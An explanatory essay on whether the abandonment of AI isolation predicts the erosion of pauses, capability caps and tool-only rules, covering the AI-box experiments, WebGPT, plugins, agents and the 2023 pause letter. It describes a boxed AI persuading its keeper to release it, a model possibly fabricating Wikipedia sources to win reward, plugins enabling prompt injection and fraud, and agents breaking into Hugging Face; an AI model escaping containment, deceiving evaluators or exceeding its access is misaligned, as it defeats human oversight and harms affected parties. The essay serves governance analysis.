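# Does the failure of AI isolation predict the failure of pauses, capability caps and tool-only rules?

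## What AI isolation was and how developers gave it up

AI isolation, which many writers call boxing, means keeping an AI system off networks, away from tools and out of contact with most people, so that it can affect the world only through a limited channel, such as a text screen read by a few engineers. From the early 1990s, people who expected machines to become smarter than humans argued about whether isolation could contain them. The companies that later built large language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to generate more text) mostly did not isolate them. Between late 2021 and late 2024, they connected their models to the web, then to code interpreters and other companies' services, and finally to whole desktop computers.

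Isolation is one of several proposals to make AI safer by restricting it or its development. Others would limit AI to answering questions, allow it only as a tool, cap how capable a model may become, or pause development. People often conflate these proposals, though each restricts something different.

### What each proposal restricts

Isolation restricts an AI's connections to the outside world. OpenAI's launch announcement *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) describes a small example, a Python interpreter in which ChatGPT could run code behind a firewall that blocked the code from reaching the internet. The firewall did not limit how clever the model was or how long it could work on a problem. *Superintelligence 13*, the notes of an online reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), reports his two reservations about isolation, that an AI has to interact with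 the world to be useful and that small interactions are hard to eliminate.

An oracle is a system whose output is restricted to answering questions. Bostrom's example of a narrow oracle, according to the same group's *Superintelligence 15*, is a pocket calculator. Being an oracle is different from being isolated, since an oracle could read the whole web before replying and an isolated system might run long projects of its own inside the box. Bostrom also thought that anyone able to build a good oracle could probably build a generally capable AI, so limiting a system's output does not remove the know-how needed to build a more general one.

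Tool AI restricts autonomy. The term comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who criticised the Singularity Institute, an early AI-risk organisation, for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. His example of a tool, reproduced in the forum post *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps. It plans routes far better than its user can and displays the result, but it has no goal that it tries to advance, and the user decides whether to drive. An agent chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little human involvement. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the essayist Gwern, traces Karnofsky's idea to a July 2011 discussion and argues that tools tend to become agents.

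A capability cap limits how capable a model may be. A government could set it directly, by testing models and forbidding any that score above a set level, or through a proxy. The usual proxy is compute, the amount of processing used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. For example, a government could forbid training any model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Bostrom called deliberately limiting an AI's abilities "stunting" and noted that the level is hard to choose, because a model weak enough to be safe may be too weak to be useful. Developers could instead limit the information a model receives, but a strong AI may infer a great deal from very little.

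Under a pause, developers stop training or releasing systems beyond a stated level, for a fixed time or until a condition is met. Pacing is a milder measure that lets capabilities keep growing, but more slowly. The best-known request for a pause is an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, dated 22 March 2023. It called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. OpenAI announced its plugins on 23 March.

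### From the box to the browser

People doubted AI isolation almost as soon as it was proposed. The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested confining superhuman machines so that people could examine their results and use them safely. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical" in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house with a limited data connection to jailers who think a million times more slowly. Given some years, he argued, the prisoner would surely find "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. At Vinge's ratio, the prisoner could do five years of thinking in less than three minutes of the jailers' time.

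In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became the most prominent pessimist about AI risk, turned the same worry into a game. He played a boxed AI, and a volunteer who believed in boxing played the gatekeeper, who could let it out. They talked over a private text channel for at least two hours. The gatekeeper could refuse to release the AI for any reason or none, but had to keep talking. The release had to be real and voluntary, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words did not count. If the gatekeeper refused throughout, Yudkowsky would pay $10 in the first game (March 2002, against Nathan Russell) and $20 in the second (July 2002, against David McFadzean). Neither player could ever disclose what they had talked about.

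Yudkowsky got out both times. He then played three more games and lost two of them, according to the wiki article *AI-box experiment*. This is thin evidence, and he called it "strictly anecdotal". He played the AI in all five games, and because of the secrecy rule, nobody else can judge whether his arguments would work on a different gatekeeper. The set-up also left out precautions that a real laboratory could take, such as requiring a whole committee to agree to the release. Yudkowsky suggested that variant but said he had no time to run it. The games do support the modest claim that a determined person can sometimes talk another out of a firm resolution using text alone, and Yudkowsky was arguing against the belief that this could never happen.

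Under one of Yudkowsky's rules, the AI did not win if the gatekeeper gave it a connection that could only send GET requests, the type of message a browser uses to fetch a page. Yet he listed such a connection among the things a real AI "could obviously use to get loose".

*Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, analysed question-answering systems and concluded that even this narrow design presents considerable difficulties. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) grouped isolation and stunting with other ways of limiting what an AI can do, such as tripwires, which are hidden tests that shut a system down if it crosses some line. According to a summary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he argued that people would have to put any such control in place before an AI became superintelligent, because afterwards it might be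 impossible to constrain the machine at all. In a 2015 interview reposted in Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015), he said that limits could help in the early stages, but he did not expect them to hold a superintelligence even for a short time.

The reading group's notes on the book already compared isolation with slowing research, on the grounds that both gain time but leave careful developers exposed to less careful ones. The notes add that this view may be too pessimistic, since a well-controlled AI might be nearly as useful as an unconfined one, or might at least help people reach a more stable situation.

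Vinge and Yudkowsky had both imagined an isolated AI getting out by persuading or outwitting its keepers. In 2021, developers instead gave a model access to the web themselves, because a model that can look things up gives better answers. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to use a text-only browser. It could send a query to Microsoft's Bing search engine, follow a link, search within a page, scroll, and quote a passage as a reference. Human judges preferred its answers 56% of the time to those of the people who had demonstrated the browser, and 69% of the time to the highest-voted answers on Reddit. It also gave true answers more often than plain GPT-3 did on questions designed to invite common misconceptions.

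The model had live web access during training as well as in use. Nakano and colleagues noted that if the browser had let the model fill in forms, it could have edited Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source, and a training process that rewarded convincing answers would probably have reinforced this behavior. They judged the actual risk very low because the model could only search and follow existing links, and its abilities fell far short of what it would need to escape those limits. But they cited Bostrom's book on the dangers of much stronger models, and wrote that the burden of proving web access safe should grow with capabilities, "even at train time".

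OpenAI brought web access to ChatGPT, a consumer product, when it launched plugins in March 2023, starting with a small group of users. Some plugins stayed more isolated than others. The browser sent only GET requests, so it could read pages but not submit forms, which OpenAI said "reduces (but does not eliminate)" certain risks. The code interpreter had no internet access. The third-party plugins went furthest, letting ChatGPT use outside companies' services at a user's request. Twelve companies, including Expedia, Instacart and Slack, built the first ones. Before the launch, testers working for OpenAI had found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent email, get around safety restrictions and carry out prompt injection, in which text that the model reads contains instructions that hijack it. OpenAI used these findings to design safeguards and to justify a gradual rollout.

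Developers then dropped the limit on forms. In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of its Claude model that could operate a desktop computer by looking at screenshots, moving the cursor and typing. In January 2025 OpenAI followed with Operator, an agent with its own browser. One of its advertised uses was filling in forms, which Nakano and colleagues had given as an example of danger. Confirmation prompts and monitoring replaced the earlier safeguard of giving the model no way to submit forms. In 2026 some developers partly restored isolation by cutting their training systems off from the internet again after models had reached outside systems.

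### Who can lift a restriction, and at what cost

A firewall may contain a model perfectly, but the company that owns the firewall can still decide to remove it. How well a restriction constrains a model is therefore a separate question from how firmly it binds the people who run the model. The table covers the second question.

| Form of restriction | Who can lift it | What lifting it costs |
|---|---|---|
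| Voluntary default | The developer, or in some cases any user, at any moment | No penalty |
| Published company pledge | The company, by publishing a new version | Criticism, and perhaps the trust of staff and customers |
| Contract | The parties together; one party alone only by breaking it | Nothing if both agree; otherwise damages or the loss of the deal |
| National law | The legislature, or a court that strikes it down | A public political fight; a company that simply disobeys risks fines or exclusion from the market |
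| Verified treaty | The member states together; one state alone by withdrawing | Diplomatic damage, possible sanctions, and rivals who are then free to do the same |

A restriction counts as binding if someone other than the restricted party can enforce it with penalties. Defaults and pledges are not binding by this definition. A contract is binding only as long as the other party wants to keep the clause, and two companies that would both profit from dropping it can quickly agree to do so. Even a treaty can allow withdrawal. A state may leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice, but its exit is highly visible and other governments have time to react.

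Isolation sat at the top of this table, among the voluntary defaults. No law required developers to keep language models offline. OpenAI called the missing internet connection in its code interpreter "the right initial tradeoff", which suggests that it expected to revisit the choice. The principle in *WebGPT* about a rising burden of proof was an opinion in a research paper. It set no threshold and didn't say who would judge whether the burden had been met, and nobody outside OpenAI could enforce it. Customers could also end a model's isolation themselves, by writing a program to carry out the instructions in the text it produced. By OpenAI's account, many outside developers were already experimenting with similar ideas before the plugins came out.

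Participants in the online debate disagree about whether anyone campaigned to keep AI isolated. Some recall that after Yudkowsky's games, the safety community concluded that no box could hold a superintelligence, largely dropped the subject and put no pressure on the laboratories. Others recall wide agreement that isolation would eventually fail, but not that it was worthless in the meantime, and they remember some people arguing against internet access when *WebGPT* appeared. These recollections may conflict less than they seem to, because arguing on a forum falls well short of campaigning.

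Chokepoints matter for any rule that is meant to bind. A chokepoint is an input or step that so few parties control that they control the technology itself. For example, only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, so a government with influence over ASML can influence who makes those chips. Connecting a finished model to the web has no chokepoint, since it takes only ordinary software and a network connection.

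Verification means checking that another party is keeping to a rule. Nuclear inspectors do it with seals, cameras and visits. For a cap on training compute, an inspector might count chips or examine a data centre's records. Isolation would be difficult to check from outside because the same model on the same machines can go from offline to online within hours. An inspector would need to monitor a company's internal network continuously, and no outside body had that access in the years when developers were giving up isolation.

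## The argument that pauses and caps will erode as isolation did

Developers gave up isolation although nobody forced them to, and some people expect them to abandon pauses and capability caps faster. They reason that companies unwilling to make the small sacrifices isolation required are unlikely to make the larger ones that pauses and caps require. The full argument has four premises and a conclusion.

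1. Isolation was cheap compared with a pause. A company with an offline model could go on training better models and selling their answers, whereas a pause stops it from making better models at all.
2. Developers dropped isolation once connecting a model made it more useful.
3. They dropped it because of profit, rivalry between firms and rivalry between states, and these forces press harder on a restriction the more it costs.
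4. Whatever holds a pause or a cap in place is no stronger than what held isolation in place.
5. So pauses and caps will fall sooner than isolation did.

The argument depends on a fourth premise that its proponents usually leave unstated, which is that companies would lose little by dropping a pause or cap. A company keeps a restriction as long as it expects to lose more by dropping it, through fines, lost trust or anything else, than it expects to gain. With isolation the expected loss was close to zero, so even a modest expected gain was enough for companies to drop it. With a pause the expected gain is far larger, but that makes the pause more fragile than isolation only if the expected loss stays small too.

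Vinge made much of this argument in 1993, alongside his dismissal of confinement. He wrote that every advance in automation brings such a large competitive advantage that forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He expected this to hold even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it. He objected to physical confinement for a different reason, that the machine would outwit the people confining it. He returned to competition when he discussed building rules into the machine's mind. Rules strict enough to be safe would produce a clearly weaker machine, he argued, and people competing with each other would favour the dangerous version. The isolation of language models ended much as he had predicted for laws and built-in rules. Developers ended it themselves because they wanted a better product, without any model having to persuade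 them.

Thirty years later, people who wanted restrictions described the same pressures. In his April 2023 essay *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, condensed the old advice on avoiding runaway AI into a "Don't-do-list". He advised against teaching a powerful AI to code, connecting it to the internet, giving it a public API (an interface that anyone's software can use) or starting an arms race. A newsletter essay, *Four Don’t Dos That We Already Did With AI*, pointed out that developers had already done all four. In a May 2023 interview reported by Fortune (2023), Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, called the race between companies "a vicious circle".

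### How a restriction wears away

On this account, a restriction can erode without anyone deciding to abolish it. The erosion starts with a small exception that has a clear benefit. For isolation, this was *WebGPT*'s text-only browser. Nakano and colleagues thought it safe enough for so weak a model, and they may well have been right. An exception that looked reckless would meet resistance, so the exceptions that get through tend to be reasonable.

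Next, a rival matches the exception, because once one company sells a model that can act on the web, a competitor whose model can't has a worse product. OpenAI released Operator three months after Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a desktop. The timing fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since OpenAI may have been building Operator anyway.

Then users come to depend on the new ability. Once Expedia, Slack and other companies had built plugins for ChatGPT, cutting the connection would have broken their services as well as OpenAI's. By October 2023, according to Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI?* (2023), nearly every technology-related business was trying to work a chatbot or an image generator into its pitch. This dependence makes a restriction harder to restore than it would have been to keep. The pressure continued, and an essay in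 Time (2025) called the commercial drive to release powerful agents "immense".

By the end of this erosion, no one follows the original restriction. Language models were first denied web access, then allowed only to read pages, and then allowed to fill in forms after asking the user. At each stage, a developer could truthfully say that its model had limits.

A cap on training could erode the same way. PauseAI, a campaign group that wants governments to halt the development of the largest models, already proposes an exception that would let an authority approve certain training runs if developers can assure their safety. There is a good reason for this, since researchers would learn from bigger systems, but someone who thinks caps will erode would expect every company to apply and the approvals to multiply. PauseAI also acknowledges that better training data, algorithms and ways of running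 a finished model can greatly improve performance. A company could then stay under a size limit and still build what the limit was supposed to prevent. The group therefore doesn't want a pause to depend on size alone.

A complete halt is harder to erode this way, because a company that starts a forbidden training run has openly broken the rule. But someone still has to define what the halt covers, and companies can do a great deal with a model they have already trained.

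### The open letter of March 2023

The first public test of a pause came from Tegmark's own organisation, the Future of Life Institute. Its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called for a six-month halt to training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The halt should be "public and verifiable" and include every key developer, and governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange one quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outsiders to audit.

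The signatories did not say how anyone would verify the pause. A few days later, the Institute said in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the pause could apply to training runs above a compute threshold, would affect only a handful of companies, and would not remove products already on the market. The Institute believed that the laboratories would like to pause but felt pressure from competitors, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve it. So the organisers accepted much of the erosion argument's account of competitive pressure, but hoped that collective action could overcome it.

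Kahn (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. Pranksters had added some fake names early on, and the Institute had to tighten its checks. By September the letter had more than 30,000 signatures.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not sign. He told an audience at MIT in April that the letter lacked "technical nuance". He also denied that OpenAI was training GPT-5, saying "We are not and won't for some time" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He agreed with parts of the letter, according to Business Insider, and pointed out that OpenAI had spent more than six months on GPT-4 between training and release. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023) quotes him as saying that OpenAI was doing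 "other things on top of GPT-4" that raised safety issues the letter had left out.

No developer announced a pause, and Gizmodo judged that the supposed pause had been "more like a firing gun". Musk publicly launched a new AI company, xAI, in July 2023, less than four months after the letter came out. The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous "AI pause letter" still thinks a pause is needed* (2023) reported that when the six months ran out in September, Google was about to release Gemini, its next-generation model, and OpenAI had just introduced the image generator DALL-E 3 and was preparing to let GPT-4 handle images.

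The call for a pause is weaker evidence of erosion than it looks, because nobody adopted the pause. The episode shows that competing companies will not adopt a costly restriction merely because many prominent people ask them to, but it doesn't show how long they would keep one they had adopted.

Six months was also too short to test much. *Pause For Thought*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports a common view that the companies would need more than six months to prepare before training their next big models anyway. If Altman's account was accurate, OpenAI was already meeting the letter's main request in April without having changed its plans. Meanwhile, it was connecting GPT-4 to other companies' services through plugins, and the letter contained no request about connections.

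Not all the organisers expected a pause. "I was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause," Tegmark told Albergotti in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (2023). His main aim had been to let people voice their fears about AI without looking like Luddites, and by that measure he thought the letter an overwhelming success. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) credited the letter with helping to make such fears respectable, and noted that the White House had since obtained safety commitments from technology companies. Anthony Aguirre, the Institute's executive director, dismissed those commitments as "not nearly up to the task". By then he was speaking of "slowing down" AI, a milder goal than the pause he had asked for in March. "No new laws have passed," said Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, in the Future of Life Institute's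 *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023).

### Profit and national security

The letter is one case, but people who expect restrictions to fail usually argue more broadly that few restrictions have survived once the restricted thing became very profitable. In online debates about banning advanced AI, someone typically lists bans that have held, such as those on nuclear weapons on the seabed or military bases on the Moon, and someone else answers that hardly anyone had a strong reason to break them. On this view, AI is about the worst possible candidate for restraint because it is hard to define and useful in almost every industry, and its profits arrive soon while its worst harms remain speculative.

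This is a serious argument, but it can easily become circular, because a sceptic can always conclude that a ban held only because the banned thing wasn't very valuable. To test the claim, someone would have to estimate what a technology was worth to those who wanted it before looking at whether the ban survived. Without such estimates, the history of these bans, which includes both failures and successes, can't count as evidence for or against the claim.

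Rivalry between states is a harder obstacle, because no authority stands above them. The Internet Governance Project, which studies how governments and companies run the internet, made this argument in June 2026, partly by quoting its own earlier research. It argues that a moratorium would need every government and every computer firm to comply. The United States, China, Russia, India, Israel and the European Union would not trust each other enough to stop, would not want foreign inspectors examining their best hardware and software, and would each have "a strong incentive to defect". Even if cheating could be reliably detected, the group argues, the governments that complied could not force a large and powerful one to stop.

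The group draws partly on its experience of trying to promote a neutral international body for working out who was behind cyberattacks. It concluded that everyone already knew what such a body needed to do, and that the difficulty was getting rival states to commit to it. The group reaches similar conclusions to Vinge about restraint, although it disputes his fear that self-improving AI would escape human control.

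The Project was responding to Anthropic, which had written on 4 June that the world would benefit from having a way to slow or temporarily halt work on the most advanced AI. Anthropic added that without global coordination, companies and governments would face hard safety decisions under competitive and geopolitical pressure. This is close to the erosion argument's diagnosis, though Anthropic is itself in the race and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers an actual pause infeasible. On 2 June, an American executive order had set up a voluntary scheme for federal agencies to examine powerful models for up to 30 days before wider release, down from 90 in an earlier proposal. Such early access gives the government knowledge of a model without slowing its training.

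Some politicians make a security case against restricting AI. In remarks that Democracy Now! broadcast in July 2026, a speaker, apparently President Trump, said "Whoever wins with AI is going to win" and that he didn't want to restrict American developers and come second to China. The same programme reported that more than 1,100 scientists and senior employees of AI companies had asked the American government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" AI. The signatories evidently thought that the companies needed help from governments to slow down.

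Tegmark thinks the problem with China is "overhyped". He told Albergotti that the Chinese Communist Party has cracked down harder on its technology companies than America has on its own, and that it has every reason to fear a company that builds something more powerful than the party. Aguirre told Axios that China requires official approval for products such as chatbots, which proves that a government can slow releases if it wants to. Both are right that rivalry does not stop a state from restricting its own companies. But the Chinese government did this to keep its own control, which is different from two rivals each giving up an advantage because they trust the other to do the same.

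### Abandoned by everyone, or kept only by the careful

"Restrictions will fail" can mean that those who adopt a restriction later abandon it, or that careful developers keep it while others ignore it. Vinge's remark about someone else getting there first describes the second case, in which careful developers lose out. PauseAI concedes that its own proposal has a version of this problem, since people who cared nothing for safety or the pause would eventually build a dangerous AI. Critics add that a pause would drive research underground or into countries with looser rules.

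If everyone soon abandons a pause, it gains little time and perhaps does little damage, though *Pause For Thought* raises the worry that computers would keep improving in the meantime, so progress could jump when training resumed. If only the careful obey, whoever worries least takes the lead, and the world may be worse off than with no pause. The Institute replied in its FAQ that six months is too short for others to catch up. That is plausible for six months, but less so for a pause that lasts years.

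The history of isolation supports the claim that adopters give up. OpenAI and Anthropic both professed concern about dangerous AI, and both connected their own models to the internet. *WebGPT* warned about giving models web access, but its own team had built the browser. There is no well-known case of a leading developer keeping its models offline and losing its place to a reckless competitor. Fear of that outcome may still have influenced developers. If so, the expectation that isolation would bind only careful developers was enough to make them abandon it.

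### What evidence would refute the premises

All four premises are empirical, though some are much easier to check than others. The premise that isolation was cheap would be false if keeping models offline had cost developers about as much as ceasing to improve them. This is unlikely for 2021, when web access was a research project. That could change if agents came to bring in most of a company's revenue. Isolating them would then cost nearly as much as a pause, and the argument could no longer contrast a cheap restriction with expensive ones.

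Few people would dispute that developers dropped isolation when connection became useful, although some brought part of it back for training in 2026. Their reasons for dropping it are less certain. Nakano and colleagues wanted more accurate answers and were under no pressure from a rival product, so usefulness alone may have started the process, and competition may have become the main cause later. Internal company documents could settle how much each contributed. The argument also claims that usefulness and competition put more pressure on more burdensome restrictions. That claim would be weakened if more burdensome restrictions had regularly outlasted lighter ones in the same industry.

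One case of two rival states both keeping a costly limit on a valuable military technology would refute the claim that national-security rivalry makes restraint impossible, but not the weaker claim that rivalry makes restraint unlikely.

The argument assumes that pauses and caps have no stronger safeguards against erosion than isolation had. This premise would be false if governments had enforced penalties that made companies or other states forgo large profits for many years. The March 2023 letter is not evidence of this, because companies that ignored it faced no penalty.

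## The reply that isolation was never a binding restriction

People who campaign for a pause mostly agree that developers gave up isolation for money and to keep up with rivals. But they argue that a pause would be more binding, because no law ever required isolation, and the pause they want would be a law or a treaty with penalties for anyone who broke it. Most of this argument comes from PauseAI, the Future of Life Institute, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Karnofsky criticised when it was called the Singularity Institute.

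### No law and hardly any campaign

The end of isolation shows how companies treat restrictions they are free to drop, and the campaigners never expected much from such restrictions. PauseAI's *The Feasibility of a Pause* lists two ways to control companies, law and public opinion, and calls law the better one. Tegmark took the same position in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War’s ultimatum* (2026). He praised Anthropic and OpenAI for opposing fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, but still wanted lawmakers to write those limits into law because safety "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy".

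Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI go further in *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that a plan that fails if Sam Altman or the head of Google refuses is "no plan at all". If Altman tried to shut OpenAI down, they expect its backers might replace him, and that some other company or country would carry on anyway. For them, the end of voluntary isolation is one more reason to take the decision away from companies.

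The people most worried about AI had not been asking for isolation. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, Yudkowsky and Soares recall that it was the sceptics' idea. Some fifteen years earlier, sceptics of the danger used to say that nobody would be foolish enough to let a powerful AI act freely. The two replied, much as Bostrom did, that an AI can't be useful without some channel through which it could also do harm. In their example, the AI may talk only to Alice, who builds the technology it invents. Alice will have to do many things she doesn't understand, so the AI can act on the world through her.

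That objection applies to a dangerous AI that already exists and people want to use. A pause would stop anyone from building it, so there would be no Alice to worry about. But a pause could still end the way isolation actually did, with companies deciding they didn't want it.

The reply that no campaign pushed for isolation is weaker than the reply that no law required it. The March 2023 letter campaigned very loudly for a pause, but the Future of Life Institute (2026) itself later wrote, "It was not heeded." Campaigning helps the argument only if it eventually produces something that companies can't ignore.

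### Two firms and a penalty

Any developer could connect its models to the web without asking the others. PauseAI (2024) doesn't expect a pause to last if each developer can leave it on its own, because it accepts that companies and countries won't give up a competitive advantage for long while others keep training. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected.

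The table shows invented payoffs for firm A, which can pause or keep training. Firm B faces the same choice and payoffs.

| Firm A's choice | A's payoff if B pauses | A's payoff if B trains |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 0 |
| Train, with no penalty | 5 | 1 |
| Train, with a penalty of 3 | 2 | −2 |

Without a penalty, A should train. It gets 5 instead of 3 if B pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if B trains. B reasons the same way, so both train and each gets 1, when each could have had 3 by pausing. With a penalty of 3 for training, A does better by pausing whatever B does.

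The penalty has to exceed 2, which is what a firm gains by training while its rival pauses. With a penalty of 1.5, a firm that expected its rival to pause would still train. The firm also has to expect to be caught. If inspectors detected only half of all violations, the penalty would have to exceed 4 to have the same effect.

Some people inside the companies seem to see themselves in this position. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories of the July 2026 request for tools to pace AI included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. After OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Altman said on a podcast that "We may have to pace the rate of AI development", Axios reported. But a company gives up very little by signing a request for tools, and signing doesn't commit it to using them.

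Isolation may not have been a prisoner's dilemma. In the table, both firms would rather everyone paused than everyone trained. But there is little sign that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted all models to stay offline and connected their own only because a rival did. Connection gave each of them a better product, so they might have refused a binding agreement to stay offline. Isolation is therefore a poor test of whether firms would keep a restriction they jointly preferred, and campaigners can't blame its end on a failure to coordinate. If companies feel the same way about a pause, a penalty could still restrain them, but they would lobby together against it.

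*Why I Think Pause is Impossible* raises a more radical objection, arguing that pausing is a losing strategy even under a binding treaty. One condition it considers necessary but missing is that the game continue indefinitely. In game theory, players who will meet again can keep each other honest by threatening to retaliate. A firm or state that built a superintelligence might gain such a lead that nobody could retaliate or collect a fine. So a penalty works only if inspectors find the violation before the violator gains that lead.

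Yudkowsky and Soares dispute the payoffs. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, they argue that a government which understood the danger would see nothing to gain by defecting, because a superintelligence would kill that country's people too. The 5 in the table would become an enormous loss, and governments would hold back without the threat of a penalty. They admit that a leader who saw a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone might gamble. They want a coalition prepared to use military force against such a leader as a last resort. Their argument is consistent, but it depends on leaders coming to share a belief that many experts reject. Even a company that accepts that superintelligence would be fatal could think its next model falls safely short of it.

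### Getting everyone to stop at once

*Coordinated pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes several ways to bind AI developers to a pause. In each, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, and the other developers stop work on similar models until someone has found adequate precautions. The loosest version relies on public pressure. In stricter versions, developers agree in advance to pause together, or a single auditor tests all of their models. In the strictest, the law requires the tests and the pause.

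Alaga and Schuett write that the scheme depends on goodwill unless developers or governments add monitoring and enforcement. Even willing companies might need a government's help to pause together, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors and a joint decision to stop developing a product could look like collusion. The scheme also requires isolation, since a developer would have to contain the model that failed the test, for example by cutting it off from networks.

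Campaigners differ over how many parties have to stop. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* says "we should not expect a local pause" and calls for an international one. In *Pause World*, Holly Elmore of PauseAI US thinks even a treaty between the United States and China would remove the competitive pressure to build recklessly. *The Feasibility of a Pause* claims that a ban in the United States, or even just California, could halt the most advanced work because everyone else is far behind. That would be true only while Chinese developers stayed far behind.

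*A frontier AI company should shut down* argues for a company stopping alone, because governments would have to take notice if a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars closed for fear that its product would cause human extinction. In the table, firm A would accept the 0 in the hope of persuading a government to introduce the penalty. No leading developer has tried this, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect that rivals would continue.

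### Chips that inspectors can count, and years that a ban can buy

A pause has a chokepoint that isolation lacked, because training the largest models takes huge numbers of specialised chips. *Theory of Change* points out that Nvidia designs virtually all of these chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on ASML's machines. PauseAI argues that if any one of these companies stopped, the whole industry would have to stop. Its 2024 proposal would have inspectors track chips, monitor energy use and visit data centres. Aaron Scher of MIRI, in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), proposes an international body to enforce a ban on large training runs, but acknowledges that the body's inspectors would struggle to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

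This is the most concrete difference between a pause and isolation, though it may not last. PauseAI expects hardware and algorithms to improve until someone could train a potentially superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on a home computer. It suggests that by then governments should consider limiting the publication of training methods and improvements to computer hardware. Those restrictions would affect far more people than a rule about data centres and be much harder for inspectors to enforce.

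Campaigners also point out that a pause would leave existing products alone. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that people could keep using ChatGPT, and that it "wouldn’t change quite so often". Restoring isolation, by contrast, would now break services that people rely on every day. PauseAI makes the same point, but adds that its campaign opposes few companies able to lobby. The claim about lobbying is hard to believe, since *Theory of Change* says that companies very much want to be first because the best model can sell for far more.

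A restriction also does not have to last forever. *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* answers "No". Yudkowsky and Soares expect that researchers will eventually find cheaper ways of building AI or that a rogue group will get around the ban. They would use the time to make people more intelligent through biotechnology, so that later researchers could handle superintelligence safely at the first attempt. They note that the world has gone eighty years since the atomic bomb without a large-scale nuclear war, and think eighty years without superintelligence "might well be enough".

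A reader who doubts the biotechnology plan can still accept that a ban may serve its purpose before it fails. How long it must last depends on what people need the time for. The 2023 letter called for a six-month pause. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the Future of Life Institute's later statement called for a prohibition until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable. That might take decades. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, an essay that opposes such open-ended bans, observes that governments and scientists have tended either to lift moratoriums quickly, as with the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research, or to turn them into indefinite bans. If that pattern holds for AI, it may be unusually hard to arrange a pause that lasts exactly as long as the safety work needs.

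### How much the end of isolation should change a forecast

Suppose someone thinks a binding restriction on AI, once in force, would have a 30% chance of holding, and then learns that developers have dropped voluntary isolation. The two sides disagree about how far that 30% should fall. The numbers here are only illustrative.

Let H mean that binding restrictions on AI would hold, and E that developers drop voluntary isolation. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

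P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

The campaigners think developers were very likely to drop isolation whether or not binding rules would hold, because nothing stopped them. Say the probability of dropping it was 0.90 if binding rules hold and 0.98 if they don't. The new probability that binding rules hold is then (0.90 × 0.30) ÷ (0.90 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.70) = 0.27 ÷ 0.956, or about 28%, only slightly below the original 30%.

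A critic would answer that the same greed and rivalry threaten both kinds of restriction. If so, binding rules would hold mostly in worlds where those pressures are weaker, and developers in those worlds would have kept isolation more often. Lowering the 0.90 to 0.60 to reflect this reduces the forecast to about 21%.

If a legislature had passed a binding AI law and then repealed it, the 30% forecast for the next such law would fall to about 11%. This assumes that a repeal has a probability of 0.20 in worlds where binding rules generally hold and 0.70 in worlds where they don't.

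| What happened | Probability if binding rules hold | Probability if they don't | The 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers dropped isolation; causes mostly separate | 0.90 | 0.98 | 28% |
| Developers dropped isolation; shared cause | 0.60 | 0.98 | 21% |
| A legislature repealed a binding AI law | 0.20 | 0.70 | 11% |

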